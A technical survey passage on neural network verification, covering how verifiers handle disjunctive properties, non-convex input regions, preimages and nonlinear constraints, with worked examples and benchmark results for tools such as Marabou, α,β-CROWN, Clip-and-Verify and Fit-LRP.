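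Folding an "or" can make an easy query harder. Suppose that y1 = 2s and y2 = 2t, where s and t vary independently between 0 and 1, and an output is unsafe if y1 or y2 is at least 2.2. Neither output exceeds 2, so separate bounds prove the property immediately. In the folded version the verifier has to bound

y1 − 2.2 + ReLU(y2 − y1)

from above, and this time it needs the ReLU's upper line, which has no adjustable slope. The result is s + t − 1.2, which reaches 0.8 at s = t = 1 and proves nothing. One split of the new ReLU recovers the two easy cases. It is therefore often better to keep an outermost "or" as separate queries, provided there are not too many, and to fold only what lies inside.

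Folding also lets a tool check properties that its developers never planned for. In *DNNV*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) found that some verifiers had hard-coded properties and that one tool, MIPVerify, accepted only local robustness. Their framework appends a small network, called a suffix, that classifies each output as a violation or not, which turns the original property into a robustness property of the extended network. In their example, if a clothing classifier labels an image "coat", it must score "pullover" no lower than "sneaker". With ten labels, a counterexample has to satisfy ten comparisons together, nine that make "coat" the winner and one that puts "sneaker" above "pullover".

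Shriver and colleagues found that 68 of 223 possible pairings of 13 verifiers with existing benchmarks would run without DNNV, and 166 would run with it. DNNV rewrites properties, but it also simplifies networks and converts file formats, and they did not measure how much of the gain came from the rewriting. The count includes every problem a tool accepts, whether or not the tool can solve it.

A related tool, DNNF, searches for counterexamples but cannot prove that a property holds. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes how DNNF reduces a condition on the outputs to a set of robustness problems. DNNF can then use standard attacks on image classifiers, which follow the network's gradient towards a wrong label, to search for violations of properties other than robustness.

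DNNV and DNNF can produce several problems from one property. Agate, a new entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, combines these problems into a single network. It then splits the input region and bounds the network with intervals, which give each value its own lower and upper limit. Intervals don't capture that y1 and y2 depend on the same t, so Agate's method needs the cut at t = 0.5 in the example above. Input splitting also again risks an endless loop on properties that hold by no margin. Agate's developer reports that its parser did not yet support strict inequalities, such as those in property 5. If a tool replaces < with ≤, its proofs remain valid, but a counterexample may be a tie that the specification allows.

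The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark shows how much logic a network can encode. Its proposer generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, a standard type of logical formula, with up to 100 yes/no variables, and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer. The query has only two conditions: y1 ≥ 1, which means that the formula is true, and y2 ≤ 0, which means that every input is exactly 0 or 1. Any list of zeros and ones satisfies the second condition, so a verifier can never refute it alone. Half of the formulas are unsatisfiable, and for those the verifier has to show that the two conditions cannot both hold. Although the output condition is short, deciding such formulas is a classic NP-complete problem.

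### Splitting cases inside the solver

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle logic and arithmetic in separate components. A SAT engine, which deals only with true and false, picks an alternative from each "or". A theory solver then checks whether the chosen arithmetic conditions can all hold. If they cannot, the engine backtracks and tries a different combination. This architecture is called DPLL(T).

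The theory solver handles an "and" of linear output conditions easily, because it can add them to the equations that describe the network. In the example, y1 ≥ 1.2 implies t ≥ 0.6, and y2 ≥ 1.2 implies t ≤ 0.4. These limits contradict each other, so the solver returns "unsat" without splitting.

ReLUs are a bigger problem, since each one is also an "or": either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. An SMT solver that treats ReLUs this way runs into the worst case of 2^n sub-problems for n ReLUs. Reluplex postpones these choices. It allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, repairs them step by step, and splits a ReLU only after five repairs. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues also tested general-purpose SMT solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. CVC4 and Z3 solved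 none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Reluplex solved all eight. Compared with 300 ReLUs, an output "or" with four alternatives adds little work, since it multiplies the number of cases by at most four.

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its search as sound and complete for linear and piecewise-linear constraints, including max and ReLU. A user can therefore write "a ≥ 0 or b ≥ 0" as max(a, b) ≥ 0. To handle y = max(a, b), Marabou first records that y − a and y − b are both at least 0. It then splits into the case y − a ≤ 0 and the case y − b ≤ 0. Each case changes only the limit on one variable, so the solver need not rebuild its table of equations. Wu and colleagues found that splitting this way cut the linear solver's running time by more than half.

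Marabou can also output a proof when it returns "unsat". For each case at the end of the search, the proof gives a linear equation that cannot hold within the limits on the variables. In the example, that equation is y1 + y2 = 2, which cannot hold if both outputs are at least 1.2. A separate program can check this arithmetic afterwards. Marabou produced such proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems, with more than 1.46 million final cases in total.

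A good solver also avoids repeating failed combinations. If it has made eight nested choices and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three together instead of trying their alternatives. NeuralSAT adds conflict-driven clause learning, which records the choices responsible for a contradiction as a new condition so that the solver avoids the same combination elsewhere in the search. Ladner and colleagues describe NeuralSAT as combining this technique with bounds on the network, which rule out impossible cases.

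### Binary variables

Mixed-integer programming extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. A variable b that can only be 0 or 1 can encode each ReLU, y = ReLU(z), with four linear constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M(1 − b), y ≤ Mb.

M is a constant larger than any value that y or −z can take. If b = 1, the constraints force y = z, and if b = 0, they force y = 0 and z ≤ 0. Katz and colleagues used an equivalent encoding with two binary variables per ReLU.

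An output "and" needs no binary variables, because its conditions are ordinary constraints. An "or" needs one for each alternative. For "y1 ≥ 2.2 or y2 ≥ 2.2" the constraints are

y1 ≥ 2.2 − M(1 − b1), y2 ≥ 2.2 − M(1 − b2), b1 + b2 ≥ 1.

The last constraint enforces at least one of the alternatives. The encoding's size grows linearly with the formula's size, and the method is complete for ReLU networks because the solver can try both values of every binary variable if necessary.

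The solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which leaves a linear program. How much this step can prove depends on M. In the earlier example, y1 = 2t and y2 = 2(1 − t), and neither output reaches 2.2. With M = 2.2, the smallest constant that works, the constraints become y1 ≥ 2.2b1 and y2 ≥ 2.2b2. Adding them gives y1 + y2 ≥ 2.2, which is impossible because the sum is 2, so the solver does not need to branch. With M = 3, the values t = 0.5 and b1 = b2 = 0.5 satisfy every constraint, so the solver has to branch. Good bounds on the network's values therefore help even when a mixed-integer solver does the final search.

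In the 2017 comparison, the commercial solver Gurobi answered three of the eight queries within about a second and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) still consider the full encoding too computationally demanding for large networks. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the encoding only for smaller networks.

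Zhou and colleagues instead use part of the encoding in bound propagation. Suppose branch and bound has proved the property for all inputs on which neurons 1 and 3 both output zero. Then at least one of the two must be active in any counterexample, so b1 + b3 ≥ 1. This constraint is called a cutting plane, and it can tighten the bounds in other branches, including those where the verifier has split neither neuron. It plays the same role as a learned clause in NeuralSAT, and α,β-CROWN can apply it on a graphics processor without calling a mixed-integer solver.

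## How are input regions with slanted faces or holes handled?

A region made of boxes is easy to handle because a verifier can check each box separately. A box with a box-shaped hole can also be handled this way, by splitting what remains into boxes. In two dimensions, four rectangles cover a square with a smaller square cut out of it. With n inputs, it takes 2n boxes.

Slanted faces are harder because no finite number of boxes fills a triangle exactly. The verifier either encloses the region in a box, which gives looser bounds, or works with the slanted faces directly.

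### One linear bound, two pieces

Take the neuron from the first section again, y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its linear upper bound over the square was y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2. Suppose the specification now covers only two parts of the square:

- P1: x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the triangle below the diagonal
- P2: x1 ≥ 0.9 and x2 ≤ 0.3, a small box at the lower right

The claim is that y ≤ 0.7 on both. The region is non-convex because it contains (0, 1) and (1, 0.3) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.65).

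The smallest box around P1 and P2 is the whole square, where the linear bound reaches 1, so a verifier that concretizes on the box can't prove the claim. If it concretizes on each piece instead, it gets 0.5 on P1 and (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65 on P2. Both are below 0.7, so the verifier proves the claim without splitting.

These numbers are still far from the exact values because the verifier drew the relaxation for the whole square. On P1, the pre-activation z = x1 + x2 − 1 is never positive, so a verifier that applies P1's constraint when bounding the neuron finds that y = 0. On P2, z lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Recomputing the upper line for that range gives y ≤ 0.75(z + 0.1), which reaches the exact maximum of 0.3. Using the region's shape can therefore tighten the bounds both when the verifier computes the ranges of hidden neurons and when it concretizes the final bound.

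### A single linear bound cannot see a hole

The convex hull of a region is the smallest convex set that contains it. A linear function has the same maximum on a region as on its convex hull, and the proof is short. Let M be the maximum of a linear function g on the region. Every point p of the hull is a weighted average of points p1, …, pk in the region, with weights λ1, …, λk that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Since g is linear,

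g(p) = λ1 g(p1) + … + λk g(pk) ≤ M.

So g never exceeds M on the hull, and it reaches M there because the hull contains the region.

In the example, the hull of P1 and P2 has the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.3) and (0, 1). Maximising (x1 + x2)/2 over the hull gives 0.65, the same as over the two separate pieces. All of the improvement in the bound came from cutting off the corner (1, 1). Excluding the dent between the pieces did not improve it, and neither would excluding a hole in the middle.

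A hole matters when the property fails inside it. Consider the network f(x) = −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals −|x|, and the claim that f(x) < 0 whenever 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. The network outputs 0 at x = 0, so any linear upper bound that is valid on the whole interval from −1 to 1 is at least 0 there. Because 0 lies in the convex hull of the region, the bound is also at least 0 somewhere in the region. A single bound of this kind therefore cannot prove the claim, however tight the relaxation is.

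Splitting at 0 solves the problem. On the right half, f is exactly −x and the region runs from 0.1 to 1, so the maximum is −0.1. The left half has the same maximum. A verifier that ignored the hole would still find a maximum of 0 on both halves and would keep splitting around 0 forever. With more inputs, it may take several cuts through the hole before all that remains of it is a notch in the corner of each piece. The convex hull of such a piece no longer contains that corner.

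### Clip-and-Verify

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses linear constraints on the input to tighten bounds at any layer of the network. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2025. The constraints can come from the specification or from branch and bound, which produces more of them as it runs. For instance, when the verifier splits a ReLU, the condition z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 gives a constraint on the input.

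A failed bound also gives the input region a slanted face. The attempt in the first section to prove y ≤ x1 on the square gave y − x1 ≤ (x2 − x1)/2. This bound is too weak for the whole square, but it proves the property wherever x2 ≤ x1. The verifier can then add x2 ≥ x1 as a constraint and check only the remaining half.

Linear constraints can also handle curved regions. If the specification requires V(x) ≥ c for some function V, any linear upper bound on V must also be at least c, which gives a linear constraint on x.

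The more precise of the two algorithms in the paper, complete clipping, puts a constraint directly into the computation of a bound. Suppose the verifier wants the maximum of (x1 + x2)/2 on the triangle P1. It picks a number β ≥ 0 and maximises

(x1 + x2)/2 − β(x1 + x2 − 1)

over the entire square. On the triangle the bracket is never positive, so this expression is at least as large as the original one, and its maximum is a valid upper bound for every β. Because the square is a box, the maximum is easy to compute: it is 1 − β for β up to 0.5, and β beyond that. The best choice is β = 0.5, which gives 0.5, the exact maximum on the triangle.

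This replaces a linear program over all the inputs with a search for one number, the dual variable β. The bound is piecewise linear in β, and its slope can change only where some input's coefficient changes sign. With n inputs there are at most n such points, so the verifier sorts them and picks the one that gives the best bound, in time proportional to n log n. Zhou and colleagues prove that the result is exact for a single constraint. They note that the procedure is equivalent to the greedy solution of the continuous knapsack problem, in which the goods being packed can be divided.

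When there are several constraints, each has its own dual variable, and complete clipping adjusts these one at a time. The bound stays valid throughout but may not be as tight as possible. For example, suppose we want to bound the maximum of x1 on the square, subject to x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1. Either constraint alone allows x1 = 1, but together they limit x1 to 0.5. If both dual variables start at zero, changing only one of them cannot bring the bound below 1. Setting both to 0.5 gives the correct maximum, 0.5.

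Such losses were small on average in a test on one ACAS Xu problem, with a mean error of 0.00085. A round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi took about 2.5 seconds to find exact solutions. Zhou and colleagues also tried Google's PDLP, a solver that runs on graphics processors. When limited to 20 iterations, it failed to return a valid bound in 38% of cases.

Relaxed clipping, the algorithm that needs less computation, uses each constraint to shrink the box. On the full square, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 excludes no value of x1 or x2 taken separately, so the box doesn't shrink. After a split, x1 ≥ 0.5 in the right half, so the constraint implies x2 ≤ 0.5. The maximum of the bound (x1 + x2)/2 there drops from 1 to 0.75. The smaller box tightens the bounds on every neuron, and computing it takes one formula per input.

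The table gives results on three competition benchmarks. The first, lsnc, concerns the stability of controllers, and nn4sys concerns networks used inside computer systems.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With complete clipping | Time without clipping | With complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
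| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

On lsnc, reducing the number of subproblems by 96% reduced the time by only 27%, because each subproblem took longer to solve. On nn4sys, complete clipping nearly doubled the time. Relaxed clipping was the better choice there, and its fastest version took 1,166 seconds.

The gain from clipping is clearest on hard problems. One task is to prove a property of a simulated quadrotor over a thin curved shell, 0.2 ≤ V(x) ≤ 0.20001. α,β-CROWN timed out after three days without clipping, but finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping.

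### Fit-LRP: one linear program per polytope

Yarbrough and colleagues argue that Clip-and-Verify cannot clip to a non-convex region and that its bounds get looser as a region gains faces. Their paper, which is still under review, proposes Fit-LRP, a method that changes only the last concretization. The user supplies the region as a union of polytopes, along with a function f that must be negative on that region.

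For each box in the search, ordinary bound propagation produces a linear upper bound on f. Fit-LRP maximises this bound over the part of each polytope that lies in the box, using one linear program per polytope, and keeps the largest result. If no polytope overlaps the box, it discards the box. The rest is standard branch and bound, which halves each undecided box along its longest side. The point where the bound is largest always lies inside the input region, so a violation found there is a genuine counterexample.

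The method can solve its linear programs exactly because there are few of them, whereas exact solving was far too slow in the Clip-and-Verify test. The number of programs per box depends on the number of polytopes, not the number of neurons. Each program is also small, with only four or eight unknowns in the paper's experiments.

Yarbrough and colleagues test three systems.

- **Spacecraft.** The region combines an octagon of positions, minus a dock 0.2 metres wide, with an octagon of velocities. Each of the eight sides of the velocity octagon gives one query. The controller here is a classical linear one, not a neural network.
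- **Robot arm.** A network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons steers an arm with two joints, described by four numbers.
- **Epidemic.** A network with four layers of 16 neurons controls a disease spreading between eight connected populations.

For the last two, f is the rate of change of a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease shows that the system settles at its target. The Lyapunov function is a small ReLU network, which divides the input space into thousands of polytopes and is linear on each. f is 0 at the target, as −|x| was at the origin, so the specification leaves out a tiny cube around the target. Removing the cube makes 756 of the arm's 3,068 regions and 218 of the epidemic's 2,710 non-convex.

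The comparison covers four setups: Clip-and-Verify on the whole domain with a GPU, Clip-and-Verify region by region on a CPU, the CPU version with the linear programs added, and a deliberately simple branch and bound that uses the linear programs.

| System | Method | Branches in total | Branches, hardest region | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Clip-and-Verify, GPU, whole domain | 21 | – | 7.5 |
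| | Clip-and-Verify by region | 28 | 6 | 6.6 |
| | the same with linear programs | 8 | 1 | 5.1 |
| | Fit-LRP, simple search | 8 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Robot arm | Clip-and-Verify, GPU, whole domain | 56.5 million | – | 27,205 |
| | Clip-and-Verify by region | 303,942 | 36,372 | 9,701 |
| | the same with linear programs | 167,795 | 2,198 | 8,806 |
| | Fit-LRP, simple search | 135,290 | 1,853 | 8,253 |
| Epidemic | Clip-and-Verify, GPU, whole domain | 127.3 million | – | 25,665 |
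| | Clip-and-Verify by region | 474,538 | 42,543 | 6,078 |
| | the same with linear programs | 366,869 | 38,125 | 5,791 |
| | Fit-LRP, simple search | 38,356 | 909 | 4,178 |

On the spacecraft, Fit-LRP proves all eight queries without a split. For a diagonal side of the octagon, the linear bound reaches +23.1 at a corner of the enclosing box, where the spacecraft never is, but only −0.82 on the actual region. Part of Fit-LRP's advantage over the standard version of Clip-and-Verify is that the latter starts clipping only after the first split. The dock doesn't affect the result because it lies inside the octagon, so the hull of the region is the same with or without it. A single linear program that ignored the dock would also have given −0.82.

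The paper's most striking results are for the epidemic system, where the number of branches on the hardest region falls from 42,543 to 909, a factor of 47. One CPU core finishes the whole system 6.1 times faster than the GPU.

The factor of 47 compares two different search programs. Adding the linear programs to Clip-and-Verify, with everything else unchanged, only reduces the branch count from 42,543 to 38,125. Yarbrough and colleagues attribute differences in branch counts to the tightness of the bounds, since every method splits the widest side of the box. But two methods that share an exact last step still differ by a factor of 42 on this region, and they do not explain why.

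Most of the speed-up over the graphics processor comes from partitioning. Running the existing Clip-and-Verify region by region is 4.2 times faster on the epidemic model, and Fit-LRP adds a further factor of about 1.5. For the robot arm, the two factors are 2.8 and 1.2. Partitioning helps so much because the Lyapunov function has a constant slope within each region, so the verifier only has to bound the system's motion. On the whole domain, it has to bound the slope and the motion together and handle the "or" condition that excludes the cube.

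The best evidence that the linear programs themselves help comes from the robot arm's hardest region. It has 11 slanted faces, and the property holds there by a margin of only 0.000053. Adding the linear programs to Clip-and-Verify cut the number of branches by 95% and the time from 103 seconds to 10.4. This region is convex, so the gain again came from handling slanted faces, not a hole.

Yarbrough and colleagues note that Fit-LRP is limited by its lack of GPU support, because linear programming is better suited to CPUs. They also note that it first needs a good partition into polytopes, which is difficult to find when a network has many linear regions.

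### Carrying whole sets through the network

Linear bound propagation summarises a region by a few bounds. Other methods describe the region as a set and compute what each layer does to it, ending with a set that contains every possible output. These methods differ in how they represent the set.

| Set | Form | Shapes it can take | Treatment of an unstable ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1 | convex and symmetric about the centre | encloses the graph in a parallelogram |
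| Star set | centre plus fixed vectors, with any linear constraints on the factors | any polytope | exact, by splitting into two stars, or encloses the graph in a triangle |
| Polynomial zonotope | like a zonotope, but factors may be multiplied together | curved and non-convex, always in one piece | replaces the ReLU by a parabola plus an error term |
| Hybrid zonotope | like a zonotope, with linear equations between factors and some factors limited to −1 or 1 | any finite union of polytopes | exact, with one two-valued factor |

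Zonotopes take the least computation of these but cannot represent even the triangle P1, which is not centrally symmetric. PyRAT and CORA both rely on zonotopes, while NNV and nnenum use star sets. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks PyRAT third, CORA fourth, NNV fifth and nnenum sixth among seven tools.

A star set can start from any polytope, including one with slanted faces. A layer's weights change only the centre and the vectors, and a split adds only a constraint on the factors. *NNV* (2020) notes that both operations are easier for star sets than for ordinary descriptions of a polytope. The set keeps the constraints that define the original faces, so each later linear program includes them.

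In the example, the exact method starts with two stars. For P1, z is never positive, so the method sets y to 0. For P2, it splits the star at z = 0, setting y to 0 where z is negative and to z where z is positive. The resulting output range, 0 to 0.3, is exact.

The number of stars is a problem because it can reach 2^v in the worst case for a network with v neurons, according to *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022). This was manageable on the small ACAS Xu networks, where *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that exact star sets were on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) still describes the exact method as often infeasible for very large networks.

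The approximate method keeps a single star by enclosing the graph of each unstable ReLU in a triangle. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) explains that each triangle adds one new factor to the star. The method was about 118 times faster than Reluplex in the comparison above, but it can return "unknown".

Polynomial zonotopes can bend. With a single factor a between −1 and 1, the points (a, a²) trace an arc of a parabola, which is non-convex. For an unstable ReLU with the range [l, u], one of the approximations that Kochdumper and colleagues use is the parabola

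u(z − l)²/(u − l)².

For the neuron on the full square, with l = −1 and u = 1, this is (z + 1)²/4. It lies above the ReLU by at most 1/4, so adding an error term between −1/4 and 0 encloses the true graph. The zonotope's parallelogram for the same neuron is twice as tall, with a height of 1/2.

Each layer lengthens the description of a polynomial zonotope, so Kochdumper and colleagues recommend simplifying it after each layer in deep networks. A polynomial zonotope also cannot describe two separate boxes, because it is the continuous image of a cube and therefore always connected.

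Hybrid zonotopes can represent input regions with holes by combining continuous factors with two-valued ones. For example, if b is either −1 or 1 and ξ ranges from −1 to 1, then 2b + ξ covers exactly the intervals from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. Each further two-valued factor can double the number of pieces.

*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci et al., 2023) shows that a hybrid zonotope can exactly represent the set of a ReLU network's input-output pairs. The representation uses four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations per neuron. The user can then intersect this set with any input region, including one with holes, without rebuilding it.

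The description is compact, but using it to answer questions is still hard. Finding the largest output requires solving a mixed-integer program, a type of problem the previous section described as too demanding for large networks. In one example from Ortiz and colleagues, a network with 40 neurons has 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations of two-valued factors, of which only 829 are possible. Their other examples are smaller still, and *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) confirms that the method works only on small networks for now.

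Since a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, one could try to build the set so that ignoring the two-valued restriction yields exactly the hull. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) calls such sets sharp. An ordinary linear program then finds the exact maximum, but the set becomes large. For the inputs on which a network with 20 neurons exceeds a threshold, the hull needed 2,047 factors and 1,792 equations.

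### Working backwards from the outputs

Sometimes the task is to find all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. For example, an engineer may want to find all the states from which a controller will steer a robot into an obstacle. This set of inputs is called the preimage of those outputs, and it is usually non-convex.

The exact star method can compute preimages as a by-product. Each output star has the same factors as the inputs it came from, so the constraints that select unsafe outputs also select the inputs that cause them. NNV can use this to construct the complete set of counterexamples if the network is small enough for exact analysis.

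*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, a method for enclosing the preimage. For a given direction in the input space, INVPROP computes a limit that no point of the preimage passes, which gives a half-space containing the whole preimage. Intersecting the half-spaces for many directions gives a polytope around the preimage's convex hull. To follow a non-convex preimage more closely, INVPROP can divide the input space and enclose the preimage separately in each part.

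For example, suppose we want the inputs in the square for which the same neuron gives y ≥ 0.5. The usual bound is y ≤ (z + 1)/2, so y ≥ 0.5 implies z ≥ 0. That condition is still loose, but it shows that the neuron is active on every input we want. On those inputs y equals z, so the relaxation is no longer needed and the exact preimage is z ≥ 0.5, or x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5.

Ordinary bound propagation computes the range of each layer from the layers before it. Here a condition on the output tightened the range of an earlier neuron, which in turn tightened the conclusion drawn from the output. INVPROP therefore goes through the layers repeatedly. It multiplies the output condition by a nonnegative number and adds the result to the quantity being bounded, much as Clip-and-Verify does with an input constraint. INVPROP needs no linear programming solver and runs on graphics processors.

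Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a simple controlled system with two state variables and a rectangular obstacle. To find the states that lead to a collision after several steps, they applied the backward calculation once per step, so any looseness accumulated from step to step. The result was more than 2,500 times tighter than that of earlier work and 2.5 times faster to compute. For a quadrotor with six state variables, it was 257 times tighter. At the tenth step, the repeated passes alone shrank the enclosure's volume by four orders of magnitude.

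The enclosure contains every dangerous state, so any state outside it is safe, at least for the number of steps considered. The same idea speeds up ordinary verification. In a robustness query, the verifier can consider only inputs that the network misclassifies, and if the enclosure of that set is empty, this proves the property. α,β-CROWN now includes the method, and Kotha and colleagues used it to verify additional properties on several benchmarks, including a competition network with 167,000 neurons.

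Computing preimages exactly is harder than answering a single query. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The paper's method, RF-ProVe, scales better than exact computation but gives only probabilistic guarantees. It trains randomised decision trees on sampled inputs to propose regions where the output condition holds, then refines the regions with further samples. It guarantees, with high confidence, that nearly all of each region satisfies the condition and that the regions together cover most of the preimage. A region may still contain a few violating inputs, so it is not a proof in the sense used so far.

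## Can a nonlinear relation between inputs and outputs be checked?

Suppose a cruise-control network receives the gap d to the car ahead and the speed v at which the gap is closing, and outputs an acceleration a. If the car ahead keeps its speed, braking at a steady rate −a shrinks the gap by v²/(−2a) before the two speeds match. The car avoids a collision if this is no more than d, which means v² ≤ −2ad. The condition squares one input and multiplies the other by the output, so no list of linear constraints can express it.

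The usual workaround is to add layers to the network that compute the relation, as with "and" and "or". Here they would compute m = v² + 2ad, using a skip connection to carry v and d past the other layers. The verifier would then check only whether m can be greater than 0, which requires bounding a square and a product.

### LinearizeNN and ml4acopf

Two competition benchmarks work like this. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the descriptions that their proposers wrote.

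In LinearizeNN the relation is still linear. Its proposers had approximated an aircraft-taxiing controller by a set of linear models, each valid in its own region, and wanted to know whether the network f stays close to them. For a model with matrix A and offset b, and with margins L and U, the requirement is

Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U.

The controller steers the aircraft using camera images, but the network under test has only four inputs. Two describe the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line. The other two range from −0.8 to 0.8 and represent changes in the surroundings. An image generator inside the network turns these four numbers into a picture for the controller.

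The skip connection and the extra layer are both linear, so they add no error of their own. They also let the verifier bound the difference f(x) − Ax as a whole. For example, if f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 and we compare it with x itself, bounding the two separately shows only that each lies between 0 and 1, which allows a difference of 1. Linear bound propagation through the extended network gives x − x, which cancels to 0. In VNN-LIB 2.0, an author can write the comparison in the query file and leave out the skip connection, but a verifier still has to subtract before it concretizes.

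The ml4acopf benchmark needs real nonlinear arithmetic. It concerns AC optimal power flow, the problem of deciding how an electricity grid should meet a given demand. A network predicts the solution, and the question is whether its predictions respect the constraints of the original problem. There are four types:

- the power entering and leaving each node balances
- the flow on each line stays within its limits
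- each generator's output stays within its limits
- each voltage stays within its limits

The flow on a line depends on the product of the voltages at its two ends and on the sine and cosine of the difference between their phase angles. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the proposers put the whole calculation into the network file. One part, made of matrix multiplications and ReLUs, predicts the plan. Another part computes how badly the plan violates each constraint, using squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids (S-shaped functions that rise from 0 to 1). The specification requires the worst violation to stay below a tolerance for every demand in a box around a demand with a known solution.

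The networks have between 22 and 402 inputs and up to 680,000 parameters. The proposers chose the size of the box and the tolerance so that a simple gradient-based attack finds no counterexample. They also acknowledge that the disturbances do not exactly match physical laws, so a proof covers some demands that may never occur on a real grid. A proof also establishes the intended property only if the added equations are right. A wrong sign in a power-flow formula would give a valid proof of the wrong property, and an engineer is less likely to spot the error in an ONNX graph than in a written formula.

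### How to bound a product

The claim that x(1 − x) ≤ 0.3 for every x from 0 to 1 is true, because the largest value of x(1 − x) is 0.25, at x = 0.5. A verifier usually treats the expression as a product of a = x and b = 1 − x, and bounds it with the McCormick inequalities.

These follow from multiplying numbers that cannot be negative. If a lies between l and u, and b lies between p and q, then (a − l)(q − b) ≥ 0 and (u − a)(b − p) ≥ 0. Multiplying out and rearranging gives two upper bounds:

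- ab ≤ qa + lb − lq
- ab ≤ pa + ub − up

The products (a − l)(b − p) and (u − a)(q − b) give two lower bounds in the same way. All four bounds are linear in a and b, so bound propagation can use them as it uses the lines around a ReLU.

In the example, a = x and b = 1 − x both range from 0 to 1, so the upper bounds ab ≤ a and ab ≤ b become x(1 − x) ≤ x and x(1 − x) ≤ 1 − x. Together they are weakest at x = 0.5, where both give 0.5. A verifier that keeps only one linear bound can use their average, which is 0.5 for every x. Since 0.5 is more than 0.3, the attempt fails either way.

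Now split at x = 0.5. On the left half a lies between 0 and 0.5, and b lies between 0.5 and 1. The second inequality gives

ab ≤ 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25 = 0.25,

because a + b = 1. The right half is the mirror image and also gives 0.25, so one split proves the claim.

The position of the split matters. If the verifier splits at 0.3, the bound on the right-hand piece is 0.35, so the verifier has to split again. The way the formula is written matters too, because the same expression needs no split when written as x − x². The graph of x² curves upwards, so it lies on or above each of its tangents. The tangent at 0.5 gives x² ≥ x − 0.25, so x − x² ≤ 0.25. Whoever adds the extra layers can therefore make a property easier or harder to prove without changing its meaning.

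Splitting a ReLU makes it exactly linear on each side, but a product remains nonlinear after a split. For a in [l, u] and b in [p, q], the largest gap between ab and its McCormick bounds is (u − l)(q − p)/4, which shrinks with every split but never reaches 0. Splitting neurons, like splitting inputs, can therefore run forever on a property that holds with zero margin. For example, these bounds prove x(1 − x) ≤ 0.25 only if a split falls at exactly x = 0.5.

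### GenBaB: choosing what to split, and where

α,β-CROWN could bound sines, sigmoids and products for some time before it could split them. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* added the missing part, a method called GenBaB. It keeps the existing linear bounds. If those do not prove the property, GenBaB picks a neuron that feeds a nonlinear function, cuts its range [l, u] into [l, p] and [p, u], and draws new linear functions on each side.

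GenBaB picks the cut p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides. Doing this for every neuron during verification would take too long, so GenBaB computes the best cut for each range in a fine grid in advance and stores the results. During verification, it uses the cut stored for the closest range. Building this table, which happens only once per model, took from 49 seconds for networks with sigmoids to about 13 minutes for networks that multiply values together.

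Sometimes one neuron feeds several nonlinear functions. In an LSTM, a type of network for sequences, the same stored value goes into both a multiplication and a tanh. Splitting that value's range tightens the bounds on both functions, so GenBaB adds up the areas for all the functions the neuron feeds.

Choosing the neuron is harder, because computing a full new bound for each of the many candidates would use up the time limit. GenBaB estimates the bound instead. Cutting one neuron's range changes only the lines for the functions directly after it, so most of the earlier calculation is still usable. GenBaB recomputes the bound down to that neuron and stops there. It then replaces the neuron with linear bounds in terms of the network's input, which it saved during the first verification attempt, and concretizes. An older rule for ReLU networks also stops early, but it ignores the remaining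 linear terms.

Most of the tests of GenBaB were on the robustness of image classifiers, with ε = 1/255 and 300 seconds allowed per image. The tests excluded images for which basic bound propagation could already prove robustness or an attack found a counterexample. The table shows for how many of the remaining images each method proved robustness. "4 × 100" means four layers of 100 neurons.

| Network | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Most that could be proved |
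|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 | 100 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 22 | 100 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 | 100 |
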